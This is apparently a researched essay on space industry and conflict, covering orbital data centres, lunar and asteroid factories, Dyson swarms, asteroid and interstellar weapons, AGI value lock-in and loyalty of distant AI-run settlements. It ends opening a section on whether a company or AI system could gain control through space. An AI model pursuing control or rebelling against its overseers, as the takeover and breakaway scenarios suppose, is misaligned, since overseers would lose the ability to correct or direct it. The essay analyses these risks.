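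AI could also shorten the delay before an interceptor fires. Cutting it from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed against the Chinese field by 16 percent, to 22,985. But software can't make a missile clear the clouds sooner, and earlier studies assumed that sensors wouldn't detect one until it was about 7 km up, 30 to 45 seconds after launch. *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* (Priedhorsky and Wells, 2026) considers firing interceptors early to gain time. Lair and colleagues warn that a 15-second delay would leave almost no time for a human to decide, and that the system might attack a harmless space launch.

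Because of orbital geometry, every missile that China adds still requires about 250 more interceptors in orbit. AI-run factories could build missiles as well as satellites, and if both sides' costs fall by the same factor, the attacker keeps its cost advantage.

A large enough industrial lead could overcome that advantage. Suppose the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to counter each new missile. A defender with three times the attacker's industrial capacity couldn't keep up, but one with 80 times the capacity, the lead that Stone associates with a four-year head start, could do so easily. The attacker might then switch to missiles that burn for 60 seconds. The defender would need about 21 times as many interceptors, raising the cost ratio to roughly 200 to one, which is more than even an 80-fold lead could cover. A defender that could afford those interceptors would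 still have to stop cruise missiles and underwater drones, and find the submarines.

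## How fast could industry grow beyond Earth?

An 80-fold lead in industry might be enough to overwhelm a rival's missiles, but nobody can build such a lead in space while every machine there has to come from Earth. Ending that dependence would take several steps. First, launches have to become cheap, and somebody needs a reason to pay for thousands of them. AI data centres are the current favourite. Machines then have to extract useful materials from the Moon or asteroids. Factories have to use those materials to make nearly all of their own parts and, finally, the solar collectors that power more factories. By December 2026, companies had made real progress on cheap launch and had begun small tests of computing in orbit, but the later steps existed only in laboratories and models.

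### Cheap launch

On November 14, 2026, SpaceX caught the upper stage of a Starship with mechanical arms on its launch tower, 22.5 hours after take-off. *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the stage had circled the Earth 14 times and released 26 Starlink satellites. SpaceX had meant to catch the booster too, but diverted it to the sea after a fuel-system alarm. The company had caught boosters on three earlier flights, so it has now recovered both halves of the rocket, but never on the same flight, and it has not yet reused an upper stage.

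Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates how much reuse would lower launch costs, assuming that a Starship costs $90 million to build. If SpaceX discarded the whole rocket after each flight, reaching orbit would cost about $475 per kilogram. Flying each booster ten times would cut that to $228, and flying each upper stage ten times as well would cut it to $93. If both flew 25 times, the cost would be $51. Reuse could not lower the cost below about $13, which covers fuel and ground operations.

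Ten flights is a modest target for a booster, since SpaceX's Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times. It is much harder for an upper stage, which heats to over 1,400°C as it re-enters the atmosphere. These figures are also SpaceX's costs, and without serious competitors it could charge customers far more.

### Data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of satellites that runs AI chips on solar power. Companies are interested partly because electricity is hard to get on Earth. American data centres may need more than 100 gigawatts by 2035, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), and in many places connecting a new one to the grid can take up to five years.

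Companies plan to put far more computing in orbit than is there now. SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, has asked for 51,600. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four AI chips. It has about one kilowatt of solar power (Lemire 2026, *Google’s first orbital data center is in orbit*), a millionth of what a one-gigawatt data centre uses. Google runs the chips for 15 minutes at a time and then lets them cool (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). China has 12 computing satellites in orbit and has run one of Alibaba's language models on them.

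SpaceX is still designing its AI data center satellites. The first model, AI1, would be 70 metres across with its panels open (TechSpot, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite*, 2026). The target for the first tests is the end of 2027 (CNA, *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests*, 2026). On December 1, the chipmaker Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX's help (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026).

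The economic case rests mostly on sunlight. A satellite can orbit along the line between day and night, in almost constant sunlight. A solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and needs little battery storage.

Launch prices determine whether solar power in orbit is as cheap as power on Earth. To supply one kilowatt continuously, a satellite needs about 17.6 kg of panels like Starlink's, which cost about $1,200 to make. At $250 per kilogram, launching them adds about $4,400, for a total of $5,600. Forethought estimates that a kilowatt on Earth from solar panels, batteries and a backup gas turbine costs the same. At $1,500 per kilogram, roughly today's launch price, the kilowatt in orbit would cost over $27,000.

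Power is only part of the bill. The next table gives Forethought's estimates for one gigawatt of computing over five years:

| Where | Main assumptions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Grid power | $37.6 billion |
| Earth | Off-grid, solar and batteries only | $42.5 billion |
| Earth | Off-grid, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $100 per kg, hardware 17% lighter than on Earth | $35.0 billion |
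| Orbit | Launch at $50 per kg, hardware 54% lighter than on Earth | $30.3 billion |

At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, computing in orbit is only 5 percent cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth. Computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every row, so even free sunlight saves little, and one wrong assumption about the satellites could make orbit the more expensive choice.

The weight of satellites may limit how fast industry can grow beyond Earth. Elon Musk has talked of launching a million tons of satellites a year to add 100 gigawatts of computing, as *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) recounts. That is 10 kg per kilowatt, while Forethought's launch scenarios imply about 40 kg. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) also uses 40 kg and calculates that building and launching the satellites would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram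 in total to match infrastructure on Earth. The published price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is about $3,400 per kilogram.

### Cooling, repair and attack

Large radiators could cool data centres in orbit. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. The heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a slightly warmer radiator can be noticeably smaller. By Forethought's figures, a panel at 20°C sheds about 630 watts per square metre from its two sides, after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, and a panel at 40°C sheds about 870. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need a little over one square kilometre of radiator at 40°C, which is less than the area of its solar panels.

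The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360, which would make cooling only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving more weight by placing the chips between the solar cells and the radiator. But nobody has flown radiators this light at the scale required. If engineers can't improve on the station's 1990s design, the extra weight would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, and computing in orbit would again cost more than on Earth. The consultancy BCG (2026) is less optimistic than Forethought and lists cooling and repair as the main bottlenecks.

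There is no cheap way yet to replace failed chips in orbit, as technicians do on Earth, so a failed chip's share of the solar panels and radiators goes to waste. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, which Forethought bases on one of Meta's data centres, 38 percent of the chips would have failed after five years. The cost table allows for these failures, but nobody knows how quickly large numbers of chips will fail in orbit.

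Links between satellites are also too slow for training the largest models, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during training. Running a finished model for users is easier because each request can go to a different satellite.

AI models would be harder to steal in orbit but easier to destroy. A model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, fit on ordinary storage devices, so a dishonest employee could carry them out of a building. A satellite has no employees or visitors on board who could do this. Hackers could still get in through ground stations, and someone could tamper with a satellite before launch. Forethought suggests launching the satellites without the weights and sending them up afterwards over an encrypted link.

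Forethought thinks a large constellation of data centres would have the same cost advantage over missiles as other large constellations. That seems to overstate the advantage for satellites full of AI chips. One satellite in Forethought's shielding example carries $9 million worth of chips, and replacing it would require scarce chips as well as rockets. A government that feared losing an AI race might also be tempted to disable a rival's data centres, since it could do so without killing anyone.

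### Would launches become cheap soon enough?

Musk predicted in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought expects orbital data centres to be competitive in three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, but not to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. In its slow scenario, about 1,100 Starship flights carry four gigawatts of computing in 2031. Its fast scenario has over 10,000 flights in a year and 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030.

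A reader of Forethought's newsletter called this "far too optimistic", pointing out that even the slow scenario requires three Starship flights a day. The reader put the chance of either launch costs of $100 per kilogram or daily flights by 2032 at under 5 percent.

The November catch makes that estimate look too low for the cost, which could fall to $100 after about ten reuses of each stage. There are stronger reasons to doubt the flight rate. Falcon 9 took 15 years from its first launch to reach 165 flights a year. American regulators have approved sites for 145 Starship flights a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. Launching Musk's million tons would take about 6,700 flights a year, or 18 a day.

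Even at that rate, orbital data centres would not be a self-expanding industry, because every chip and panel would still come from Earth. They would, however, fund cheaper rockets and factories that mass-produce large solar arrays. Forethought expects chip production to limit their growth before launches do.

### Materials from the Moon and asteroids

Escaping the Moon's gravity takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed to escape the Earth's, and with no air to slow the cargo, an electric launcher could throw it into space without a rocket. Lunar soil contains plenty of oxygen, silicon, aluminium and iron, which are enough to make glass, metal frames and simple solar cells. It has very little carbon or nitrogen, but some asteroids have more of both, along with water and metal.

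Nobody has yet smelted metal on the Moon or an asteroid, let alone made a machine from it. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx missions returned about 127 grams of asteroid material between them, and an instrument on a NASA rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. In 2023 Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells from imitation lunar soil in a laboratory on Earth. The American companies Karman+ and AstroForge have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids.

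### Factories that make their own parts

In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), Philip Metzger and three NASA colleagues described how lunar industry could start small. The first machines would be crude, and people on Earth would operate them remotely. They would make simple parts for slightly better machines, which would make a larger share of the parts for the next generation, until the factory no longer needed anything from Earth.

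In the cheapest version, rockets land 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years, and the lunar industry ends up with 156 tons of machines, including 60 robots. If rockets land 41 tons, it could end up with as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. The stock of machines grows 13-fold in the first case, doubling about every five years, and almost 1,000-fold in the second, doubling about every two years. Since some of the equipment arrives late, the factory itself must grow somewhat faster than that.

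These results come from a simple model of machines that nobody has built. The robots are more plausible now than they were in 2013 because AI has improved so much, but the chemistry and chipmaking have not improved in the same way.

The last few parts are the hardest to make and matter more than their weight suggests. If a factory makes a fraction f of its own mass and imports the rest, each ton from Earth supports 1/(1 − f) tons of new factory:

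- At 90 percent, one imported ton supports 10 tons.
- At 99 percent, it supports 100 tons.
- At 99.9 percent, it supports 1,000 tons.

With Musk's million tons of launches a year, a factory that made 99.9 percent of its own mass could add a billion tons annually. That would be a huge industry by present standards, but once it reached that limit, it would grow by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling. If solar collectors needed the same share of imports, turning a thousandth of Mercury into collectors would take over 300 million years. A Dyson swarm therefore needs factories that make practically everything themselves, including computer chips.

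No factory on Earth can make all of its own parts. Some 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts but not their motors or electronics, and making the most advanced chips requires suppliers in many countries. A space factory might be able to use older kinds of chips, which are easier to make. For work on the Moon, more capable AI could run in data centres near Earth and control the robots by radio, since a signal takes only about 2.6 seconds to get there and back.

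### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 model, in which robots dismantle Mercury in 31 years, begins after somebody has already solved these problems. Its loop between collectors and mining is simple enough to follow with round numbers:

1. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 gigawatts. It turns a third of that into useful power.
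2. A tenth of the useful power, or 0.3 gigawatts, goes into throwing rock off the planet. Each kilogram takes about 9 million joules, so the launchers throw about 34 kg per second, or a million tons a year.
3. Half the rock becomes collectors that weigh about 4 kg per square metre. A year's rock is enough for about 135 square kilometres.
4. Those collectors start work five years later and beam their energy back to the mine.

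If the swarm grows at a steady rate r per year, then r = 135e^(−5r). The factor e^(−5r) appears because the collectors that start work today came from the swarm of five years ago, which was much smaller. The solution is about 0.98 per year, which gives the model's eight-month doubling time.

The swarm's growth rate depends heavily on the five-year build time. The swarm would double every 27 months with a 20-year build time and every ten weeks with a one-year build time. Stone thinks robots designed by advanced AI might turn asteroid material into collectors in days or weeks. With a two-week build time, the formula gives a doubling time of about one week.

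A result this extreme mostly reflects what the model leaves out. Stone notes that it omits what it takes to refine material and build infrastructure. Energy is the model's only constraint, so each new collector in effect comes with the diggers, refineries and launchers needed to use its power. In the last four years, when nearly all the mass leaves, the mine would have to launch about 2.6 trillion tons of rock into space every second, about 25 times what humanity now extracts in a year.

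Adding those machines slows growth less than one might expect. If they weigh nine times as much as the collectors, only a tenth of the usable rock becomes collectors. The doubling time then rises from eight months to 13, and building the swarm takes about 60 years. If only a hundredth becomes collectors, the doubling time is 2.3 years and building the swarm takes more than 120 years. So 31 years is probably too short even if the model's other assumptions hold, but a reasonable correction for the missing machines still gives decades or about a century, provided the machines can copy themselves.

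### How long a doubling might take

Kokotajlo has suggested thinking about growth in space as a number of doublings. A colony that starts at 10^9 kg, or a million tons, and grows to 10^23 kg, about a third of Mercury's mass, has to double about 46 times. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Years to reach 10^23 kg | Years to reach a thousandth of that |
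|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 8 months | 31 | 24 |
| 1 year | 46 | 36 |
| 5 years | 230 | 180 |
| 30 years | 1,400 | 1,100 |

The last row is roughly the pace of the world economy today. The size of the starting colony matters much less, since a colony a tenth the size needs only three or four more doublings. But reaching a million tons would take about 7,000 Starship flights, or several more doublings of Metzger's most ambitious lunar industry.

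Davidson estimated in 2025 that after AGI, the world's stock of machines and factories would take about a year to double, and he thought it unlikely to double every month at first. He later found faster doubling more plausible, because he decided he should have considered the more capable AI that might exist after AI had rapidly improved its own software. Forethought considers doubling in weeks possible at the limits of technology. No law of physics rules out growth this fast, since duckweed, a pond plant, can double in about two days using sunlight, water and a few nutrients.

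These estimates are for Earth, where new factories can buy parts from old ones. A lunar factory would at first have no suppliers nearby, so a broken pump could stop it for weeks. Doubling every year therefore seems a reasonable guess for mature space industry supported by very capable AI, but much too fast for the first few generations of machines. Metzger's estimate of two to five years is a better guide to those, and even that assumes working prototypes.

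### What could slow it down

Waste heat would slow the last stage of the Mercury plan. Lifting the whole planet against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If the mine did this in four years and only 1 percent of the energy stayed behind as heat, the surface would have to reach about 2,100°C to radiate it away, which would melt the mine. If the surface had to stay below 700°C, the work would take about 150 years, unless the departing rock carried away much of the heat. But under the same limit, the mine could remove the first thousandth of the planet in about three months, so heat would do little to stop someone from gaining an overwhelming amount of energy. Kokotajlo suggests mining many cold asteroids instead, which have far more surface to radiate heat.

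A shortage of a rare ingredient could also stall growth. Stone guesses that it might be a material for onboard computers, or argon, which Starlink satellites use in their thrusters. Engineers can often find substitutes, but each one requires redesigning and retesting the machines that used the original.

Radiation wears out electronics and solar cells. Google found that its AI chip survived about 20 times the dose it would receive in five years at an altitude of 550 km, although the memory began to show faults at 2.7 times that dose. At 800 to 1,000 km, chips might start to degrade within a year or two. Factories on the Moon or an asteroid could shield their computers under a few metres of rock, but solar collectors have to stay exposed. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells in low orbit lose 8 percent of their power each year. That loss would cancel the growth of an industry that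 otherwise doubled every eight years, but it would hardly affect one that doubled every year.

Distance would slow the early work most. Hayabusa2 took three and a half years to reach its asteroid and OSIRIS-REx took two. If equipment on an asteroid turned out to have a design flaw, engineers might wait years to try a replacement, even if AI designed it in an afternoon. The Moon is three days away, which is a good reason to start there.

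Much of the research needed could happen on Earth first. Nobody has yet built a factory that can make a copy of itself from rock and sunlight, even on Earth with technicians there to help. Any group that wanted to send one into space would probably test it on the ground first, where rivals might notice.

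## War at interplanetary and interstellar distances, and whether early control would last

Rivals who discovered a self-copying factory too late to build their own might try to destroy it, and its owner might try to destroy them first. A missile can reach low Earth orbit in minutes, but anything solid usually takes months to cross the inner solar system and would take years at least to reach another star. That gives a defender time to react if someone notices the attack.

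### Asteroids as weapons

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also push a harmless one onto it. Their example was the asteroid 1991 OA, which comes close to Earth's orbit in 2070. They calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer it into Earth. An asteroid 1.5 km wide would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons and probably kill more than a billion people.

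The two astronomers put the chance of a natural impact on that scale at one in a few thousand per century. If misuse is more likely than that, as they suspected, having deflection technology makes everyone less safe. They recommended tracking asteroids first, which would probably give decades of warning, and building a deflector only after finding an asteroid that needed to be deflected.

NASA has since tested one method. In 2022 its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a 170-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, Didymos. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) found that the crash changed the pair's speed around the Sun by 11.7 micrometres per second. That would shift their position by less than 4 km in ten years.

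An attacker would need a much bigger push. The distance an asteroid shifts is roughly the change in its speed multiplied by the time it then has to drift. Suppose an attacker picks an asteroid that would have passed halfway between the Earth and the Moon and aims it at the Earth's centre. The attacker has to shift it by 192,000 km, and a defender then has to shift it by only the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km. Ignoring the Earth's gravity and the curve of the orbit, they need these changes in speed:

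| Time before impact | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.6 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 1 year | 6 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 1 month | 73 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| 1 day | 2,200 m/s | 74 m/s |

The defender needs a thirtieth of the attacker's push if both act equally early. If the attacker pushed the asteroid ten years before impact, a defender with the same equipment could still prevent the impact as late as four months before. Sagan and Ostro note that a single push of more than about 1 metre per second would break the asteroid up, so the attacker might need several smaller ones, any of which could reveal the attack.

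Aiming an asteroid at a target is also harder than deflecting it, because the defender only has to make it miss. RAND's *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* calculates that a 1 percent error in the push that redirects the asteroid could move the impact by about 1,000 km, and that damaging a particular large target would require an accuracy of one part in 10,000.

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* concludes that Sagan exaggerated the danger. An asteroid is slow, easy to see and usable only once, and a large one would also harm the attacker's own side. RAND thinks an attacker who waited a month or two could find a suitable smaller asteroid that would hit with the force of a nuclear weapon. But it would take months more to arrive, so a state with nuclear missiles would gain very little.

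This argument is convincing for states on Earth if the defender has a deflector ready. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (Lubin, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) proposed a spacecraft that would use a laser to boil material off a 325-metre asteroid, so that the escaping vapour pushed it aside. The laser would have to run for one to 15 years, too long for a government with four months until impact. Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait therefore works only if everyone follows it, because once one state can steer asteroids, the others need to be able to deflect them.

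Even a sincere attempt to deflect an asteroid could start a conflict. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) points out that a partial deflection might only move the impact to a different region, endangering people who had been safe.

Founders Pledge expects the risk of someone directing an asteroid at Earth to grow if people or AI systems settle the solar system. Mining companies might then move asteroids routinely, so a change of course would look less suspicious. A power based elsewhere also wouldn't suffer from an impact on Earth, which is part of Deudney's case against settling Mars.

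### How well a laser works at a distance

A power with plenty of energy would probably prefer lasers to asteroids. Light crosses the solar system in hours, and the victim can't see a beam coming because nothing travels ahead of it. But the beam spreads on the way, and the target may have moved. Diffraction, the spreading of waves as they leave an opening, sets the smallest possible width of the spot:

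w = 2.44 λL / D

Here λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the mirror or emitter. The next table assumes infrared light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre and a mirror 1 km wide. The last column shows how far a target drifts if it changes its speed by 1 metre per second just after the attacker last saw it.

| Target | Light's round trip | Width of the spot | Target's drift |
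|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 1 m | 3 m |
| Mars, at its average distance | 25 minutes | 550 m | 1.5 km |
| Nearest star | 8.4 years | 97,000 km | 270,000 km |
| Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years | 58 billion km | 160 billion km |

The beam's spot and the spacecraft's drift both grow in proportion to distance, so the same small change of speed takes a spacecraft out of the beam at any range. At greater distances, the spacecraft has more time to make that change. Near the Moon it would have to do so almost instantly, while near Mars it would have minutes. A planet can't move out of the beam at any distance.

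### Millidge's argument that defence wins

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered the most extreme case, a war between two civilisations that each control a whole galaxy and have nothing left to invent. He concluded that a well-prepared defender could survive using far fewer resources than the attacker, whether the attacker used beams, fast projectiles or invasion fleets. Wiblin (2026), of 80,000 Hours, presented the argument in a video.

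The imagined attacker in Andromeda combines the output of about 260 million stars into a beam of 10^35 watts. The beam would take about two milliseconds to deliver the 2 × 10^32 joules needed to blow the Earth apart, rather than the few microseconds in which Wiblin says it would destroy the planet.

Focusing the beam is the harder problem. A spot as narrow as the Earth would need an emitter about 4.5 million km wide, more than three times the width of the Sun. Scattering small emitters thinly across that width wouldn't help much, because most of the light would land outside the central spot. Millidge imagines emitters thousands of kilometres wide. Diffraction would spread the beam from a 5,000 km emitter over a spot about 11.5 million km wide, so only about a millionth of the power would hit the Earth. That would still be enough to destroy the planet in roughly half an hour.

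Millidge's defenders would instead take their stars apart for fuel and live in billions of habitats on changing orbits. The same beam would need about two billion years to sweep the whole disc of the Milky Way with enough energy to melt a metre of steel. But the habitats would have to scatter quickly. If the attacker knew where one had been and it had drifted away at only 1 metre per second, the beam would need about two hours to sweep everywhere the habitat might have gone.

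### Fast projectiles and invasion fleets

A projectile can steer towards a moving target, and it doesn't need explosives. Its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), with v its speed. At a tenth of light speed, γ is about 1.00504, so one kilogram carries 4.5 × 10^14 joules, equivalent to about 108 kilotons of TNT, or roughly eight times the Hiroshima bomb.

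Projectiles travel more slowly than light, so the defender could in principle see the launch before they arrive. One fired from Andromeda at 90 percent of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. From the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, the warning would be less than six months at the same speed, about two weeks at 99 percent of light speed, and 38 years at 10 percent.

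A defender only has to push a projectile off course. Suppose a telescope spots a one-kilogram projectile at Neptune's distance, travelling at a tenth of light speed. By the time a laser can reach it, about 34 hours remain before impact. A sideways push of 52 metres per second would make it miss the Earth, and 4 centimetres per second would make it miss a habitat 10 km wide.

Wiblin says that deflecting a projectile takes vastly less energy than launching it. The pressure of light alone could push this one far enough with about a thirty-thousandth of its kinetic energy. But at Neptune's distance, a laser beam from a one-kilometre mirror would be about 9 km wide, so nearly all its light would miss a fist-sized object. The defender would need far larger mirrors, or would have to wait until the projectile was closer and then push harder. The defender would also have to spot such a small, dark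 object at that distance. Wiblin's claim is therefore plausible for a civilisation with enormous telescopes and lasers, but doubtful for one that has just begun to build in space.

An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. The rocket equation gives the mass it needs before braking:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(v/u)

Here v is the speed the ship has to lose and u is the speed of its exhaust. For a ship braking from 0.1c with exhaust at 0.03c, the ratio is e^3.33, or about 28. A force that weighs 1,000 tons after stopping must arrive weighing 28,000 tons. Wiblin describes the equipment for slowing down as "basically the same amount again", which is much too low for this ship. Its exhaust would also point towards the defenders and reveal its position. A magnetic sail, which slows a ship by dragging on the thin gas between stars, needs no fuel, but the anonymous *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*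 notes that it would give off visible radiation.

Millidge infers that galaxies would mostly stay with whoever settled them first, because conquest would use more resources than it gained. This assumes the two sides are equally strong. A reader of Wiblin's transcript objected that a civilisation with much more industry might overwhelm the defences with sheer numbers. If deflecting a projectile takes a thousandth of the resources needed to launch it, a defender could hold out against a rival with 100 times its resources but not one with 10,000 times.

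Millidge also thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars than between galaxies. Any war among humans or their machines would start at those shorter distances, and its first targets would include planets.

### The case for striking first

In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that pre-emptive strikes between star systems are nearly certain. Such a strike would resemble a surprise nuclear attack, except that it could come from any direction. It could destroy a world, and the defenders would have little hope of stopping it. A fast enough projectile would arrive soon after they learned of its launch, and planets move so predictably that an attacker could aim far in advance. A government that feared such a strike would have a strong reason to attack first.

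Gwern considers whether the threat of retaliation might keep the peace, as it has between nuclear powers. A star system could hide a fleet in deep space, with orders to attack if broadcasts from home stopped. But the fleet might not know whom to attack, as Torres also warned. Investigators can trace a missile or fallout to a particular country, whereas an interstellar attacker could secretly enter the outer reaches of its victim's system and launch comets from there. It could also steal a comet from a third party, who would then be blamed for the attack.

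The essay also describes the defender's advantages. A planet can carry heavier armour than a ship, use its oceans to absorb heat and build larger lasers. But an attacker could mount lasers on an incoming asteroid to shoot at anything sent to deflect it. Even if those lasers lost every exchange, the attack could still succeed if they held out until impact.

Whether such an attack is feasible depends heavily on the projectile's size. Gwern imagines a moon travelling at nearly light speed. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to even a tenth of light speed would take the Sun's entire output for about 800 years. Accelerating an asteroid 1 km wide to the same speed would take less than two seconds of that output, and the asteroid would hit with over 1,000 times the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. In principle, the owner of a thousandth of a Dyson swarm could supply that energy in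 half an hour, although nobody knows how to accelerate a rock that much without destroying it.

The long flight is a better reason for restraint than the energy an attack requires. An attacker at the nearest star sees its target as it was 4.2 years ago, and a projectile at a tenth of light speed needs another 42 years to get there. In those 46 years, a million-ton colony that doubled every year could grow into a Dyson swarm. The projectile might destroy a planet but leave the enemy with most of its industry and able to retaliate. Faster projectiles would reduce this problem, but even at 90 percent of light speed, the attacker's information would be nearly nine years old on impact.

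Gwern's reasoning is therefore strongest while a civilisation occupies only one or two planets, and Millidge's once its people and machines have scattered. A first mover would be building its lead in the earlier, more dangerous period, when rivals could still hope to destroy most of what it had.

### Racing to other stars and galaxies

If the first power survived that period, it would need very few resources to send out settlers. In the same paper that describes taking Mercury apart, Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a machine able to copy itself might weigh only 30 grams. With fusion engines, a probe launched at 80 percent of light speed would weigh about 15 tons, most of it fuel for braking.

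The title of *Eternity in six hours* refers to how long the Sun would take to supply the energy to launch probes to other galaxies. If collectors turned a third of the Sun's output into useful power, and launchers passed half of that on to the probes, six hours of output would launch about 1.5 billion probes, enough to send two to each of some 760 million galaxies. *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in six hours*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, notes that dust might make it impossible to launch the probes directly from the Sun, because matter is much denser between stars than between galaxies.

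A probe that leaves first may not arrive first. If one probe leaves at 50 percent of light speed and a rival's leaves ten years later at 80 percent, the rival's overtakes it after about 13 light-years and reaches the Andromeda galaxy almost 1.9 million years earlier. Speed therefore matters more than a head start for reaching other galaxies, though a head start can still decide who reaches the nearest stars first.

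Speed is expensive because faster probes need more fuel to stop. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion-powered probe carrying a 30-gram machine weighs about 20 kg if it travels at 50 percent of light speed and 13,600 kg if it travels at 80 percent. The faster probe therefore takes nearly 3,000 times as much energy to launch. Two powers that agreed to divide the galaxies could both save that energy. (Some of the extra speed would still be useful, because faster probes can reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe puts beyond slower ones.)

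With probes this small, even the more energy-intensive race would use only hours of sunlight. The economist Robin Hanson described a more serious kind of waste in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Some settlers would turn nearly everything they found into more ships, while others would stop to build somewhere pleasant to live. If the first kind launched ten ships at every stop and the second launched two, the first would have about ten million times as many ships after ten stops, as long as there were enough empty systems to settle. Most settlers at the frontier would then be the kind that used nearly everything for expansion, even if hardly anyone had wanted that at the start.

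A single power that controlled every launch could forbid this, and so could rivals with an agreement they could enforce. Either way, the rule would work only if distant settlers kept obeying it.

### Would distant settlers stay loyal?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions change because their members die, disagree and reinterpret what the founders wanted. An AGI system could keep an exact record of the founders' values, perhaps including simulated copies of their minds to consult about new questions. The institution's officials could be copies of one AGI system, restored from a checked original whenever they began to drift. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, no outsider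 could overthrow it.

The claim about keeping records is very strong. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain would fill about 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits. Suppose every bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, and a yearly majority vote among the copies corrects the errors. The number of copies then determines how often an error survives the vote:

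| Copies | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 800 million a year |
| 3 | 2,400 a year |
| 5 | One in about 125 years |
| 9 | One in about 10 trillion years |

This assumes that the errors are independent. A saboteur or a flaw in the voting software could corrupt every copy at once.

It is much less certain that an AGI would keep acting as the founders intended. Someone would first have to build a system that reliably pursued the goals they gave it. The system would then have to apply those goals to unforeseen situations while redesigning its own machines and software for unfamiliar environments. Even settlements with identical records could come to interpret them differently.

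The founders couldn't closely supervise distant settlements, since a reply from even the nearest star would take more than eight years. Even if each settlement were very likely to stay loyal, some would rebel if there were enough of them. If each of 760 million settled galaxies had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away every million years, about 760 would break away in the first million years.

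A fleet sent to retake a breakaway colony would face all the problems of invading another galaxy. If Millidge is right that defenders have the advantage, the first settlers would be hard for outsiders to overthrow but would also struggle to hold on to their own colonies. One centre could not rule for long by force, but the founders' values might still survive almost everywhere, because most settlements would have no wish to rebel and the rebels would find the neighbouring galaxies already occupied. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry distant groups of galaxies so far apart that none could interfere with another.

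For a time, the founders could still send new orders to probes they had launched. A radio message sent 1,000 years after a probe travelling at 80 percent of light speed would catch up with it 4,000 years later. But a probe that accepted new orders might also obey someone who had stolen the founders' codes, while one that refused new orders would go on repeating the founders' mistakes.

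## Could a company or an AI system gain control through space?

One company owns most of the world's capacity to reach orbit, so a company might also own the first self-copying factory in space. An AI system might eventually run the rockets and the factory. Neither a company nor an AI system starts out with an army, a territory or the power to make laws, so each would need some other way to gain control.

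### SpaceX at the end of 2026

SpaceX has launched more than 80 percent of the mass that reached orbit each year since 2023, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. In March its roughly 9,600 Starlink satellites made up about three-quarters of all active satellites able to manoeuvre. Rivals are far behind. The Next Web's *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites to use radio frequencies, waived Amazon's July 2026 deadline for launching the first 1,616 satellites of a competing network.

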